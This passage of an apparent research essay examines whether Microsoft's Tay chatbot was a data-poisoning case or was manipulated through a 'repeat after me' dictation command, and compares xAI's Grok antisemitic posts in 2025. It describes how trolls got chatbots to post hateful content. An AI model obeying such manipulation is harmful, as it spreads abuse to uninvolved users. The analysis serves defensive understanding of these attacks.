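Two papers from 2025 rely on newspaper reports of the time. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) usefully distinguish naturally bad training data from deliberately poisoned data, but they count Tay as a case of poisoning. They cite an article by Victor, a *New York Times* journalist, presumably the one that summarised other outlets' reports. In *Decoding the Black Box*, Tallam (2025) writes that malicious users exploited vulnerabilities in Tay's "learning algorithm" and blames a lack of safeguards against data poisoning. Tallam cites a 2016 article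 by Hern, who covered technology for the *Guardian*, the newspaper that had described most of Tay's inflammatory tweets as repetition.

| Work | What it claims about Tay | Source it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Racist comments "after being poisoned" | *Wired*, 2017 |
| IEEE Spectrum | Tay "internalized" trolls' language | None for this claim |
| Hack Liberty (threat matrix) | Poisoned training data led to worse replies | Microsoft's apology; in one version also *Spectrum* |
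| MITRE ATLAS | Tay repeated learned language to "innocent users" | The apology, *Spectrum* and two databases |
| *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* | Tay retrained on every conversation | Neff and Nagy |
| Sadeddine and colleagues | Trolls' interactions caused the tweets | Victor, 2016 |
| Tallam | Users exploited the learning algorithm | Hern, 2016 |

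None of the seven identifies a user whose words Tay later repeated to somebody else. They aren't independent either, since most of them go back to the apology or to press coverage from the first few days. Versions of the claim for general readers omit the sources and add detail. On its page about adversarial AI, the consultancy Deloitte states that Microsoft "retrained" Tay on its conversations and that the attack let trolls retrain it too. *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, an open textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, uses Tay as its example of how users can manipulate a chatbot's learning.

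### Tay and the definition

Poisoning has several elements, and the evidence for them in Tay's case is very uneven.

| Element | What is known about Tay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately sent harmful text | Forum posts and dictated tweets | Documented |
| They meant to change what Tay told others | The forum's instructions were for getting an offensive tweet at once | Assumed |
| Their text entered the data behind Tay's replies | Microsoft kept conversations, but has not said that the running bot drew on them | Assumed |
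| Tay retrained on the text, or began to use it, before midnight | No record of any update | Assumed |
| Replies to uninvolved people changed | No comparison of the same question before and after | Missing |
| The added text caused the change | No sentence traced from one user to another | Missing |

MITRE's statement that the attackers meant to exploit a feedback loop is as doubtful as the rest. The posters on /pol/ provoked Tay at random until the evening. They then found a method that produced an offensive tweet within seconds, so they had no need to teach the bot anything. The players who spammed Anthony Garvan's guessing game, by contrast, knew that it would reuse what they typed. The record's own word "defacing" suits Tay better than "poisoning", because someone who defaces a website puts their own words on another organisation's page without teaching the website anything.

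The replies that users didn't dictate to Tay don't fit the definition of poisoning well either. Poisoning requires an attacker who targets the system, or at least the data its developers will use. If the Gervais tweet or the Holocaust reply came from text that Microsoft gathered before the launch, the data was naturally bad, in Sadeddine and colleagues' terms. Whoever wrote that text was probably arguing with somebody else and had never heard of Tay.

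### The best case for keeping the label

Microsoft did invite people to supply data. The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review described the idea as people helping Tay learn, and aiding its creators' research, by chatting with it. Microsoft also reserved the right to keep conversations, so the trolls' messages probably reached a collection that the company intended to learn from, even if the bot on Twitter never used it. MITRE's definition in D3FEND covers adversaries who "attempt to poison" a dataset, and doesn't require that the system's replies have changed. On that reading, Tay was an attempted or accidental poisoning, which Microsoft cut short by switching the bot off.

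People who defend systems have good reason to record attempted attacks. Biggio and Roli argue that designers who only respond to past attacks will always be surprised by new ones. They recommend that designers imagine an attacker, simulate the attack and build defences before release. For Tay, a team could have had colleagues send it hateful messages from some accounts and then ask it innocent questions from others. They might well have found no learning, but people trying hard to make a bot say terrible things would have had a fair chance of finding the command that made it easy. Small chatbots had already learned racism from their users, so the threat was real whether or not this happened to Tay on 23 March.

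This is a good reason to plan against poisoning, but a weaker reason to use Tay as the example. Whether to call Tay a case of data poisoning matters because poisoning has different remedies from other kinds of failure.

| Measure | Effect on dictation | Effect on poisoning by users |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the running bot from learning | None | Prevents it until the next retraining |
| Clean users' messages before training on them | None | Reduces it |
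| Remove "repeat after me" | Prevents it | Closes one channel |
| Check every outgoing tweet | Catches some of it | Catches some of its results |

A company that takes poisoning to be the lesson of Tay may freeze its chatbot before release, clean its training data thoroughly, and conclude that it has dealt with the problem, even though strangers could still dictate what the bot says. Another company may remove only the repeat command and leave a real learning loop open. MITRE could guard against both mistakes by splitting its record into two parts. One would cover the dictation as an attack through the input, which has good evidence behind it, and the other would cover the learning, marked as unconfirmed.

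### Grok in July 2025

Nine years after Tay, another chatbot posted praise of Hitler on the same network, by then called X. On 8 July 2025 Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI apologized and attributed the posts to an update to code "upstream" of the bot, independent of the underlying language model. The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific on 7 July and ran for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, which xAI said had made the bot susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones.

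On that account, no learning took place. Employees changed the instructions, which belong to θ, and users' posts then shaped the replies through the context. Musk's explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", also concerns the input. Two days after the posts, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed instead to the bot's public instructions, which xAI had updated over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She thought that these instructions, Grok's training and the material it aggregated had all probably played a part. Both companies were explaining their own failures, and outsiders couldn't inspect the code that xAI blamed. But xAI, unlike Microsoft, named a specific change, said when it had gone live, and promised to publish the bot's new system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives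 before any user's message.
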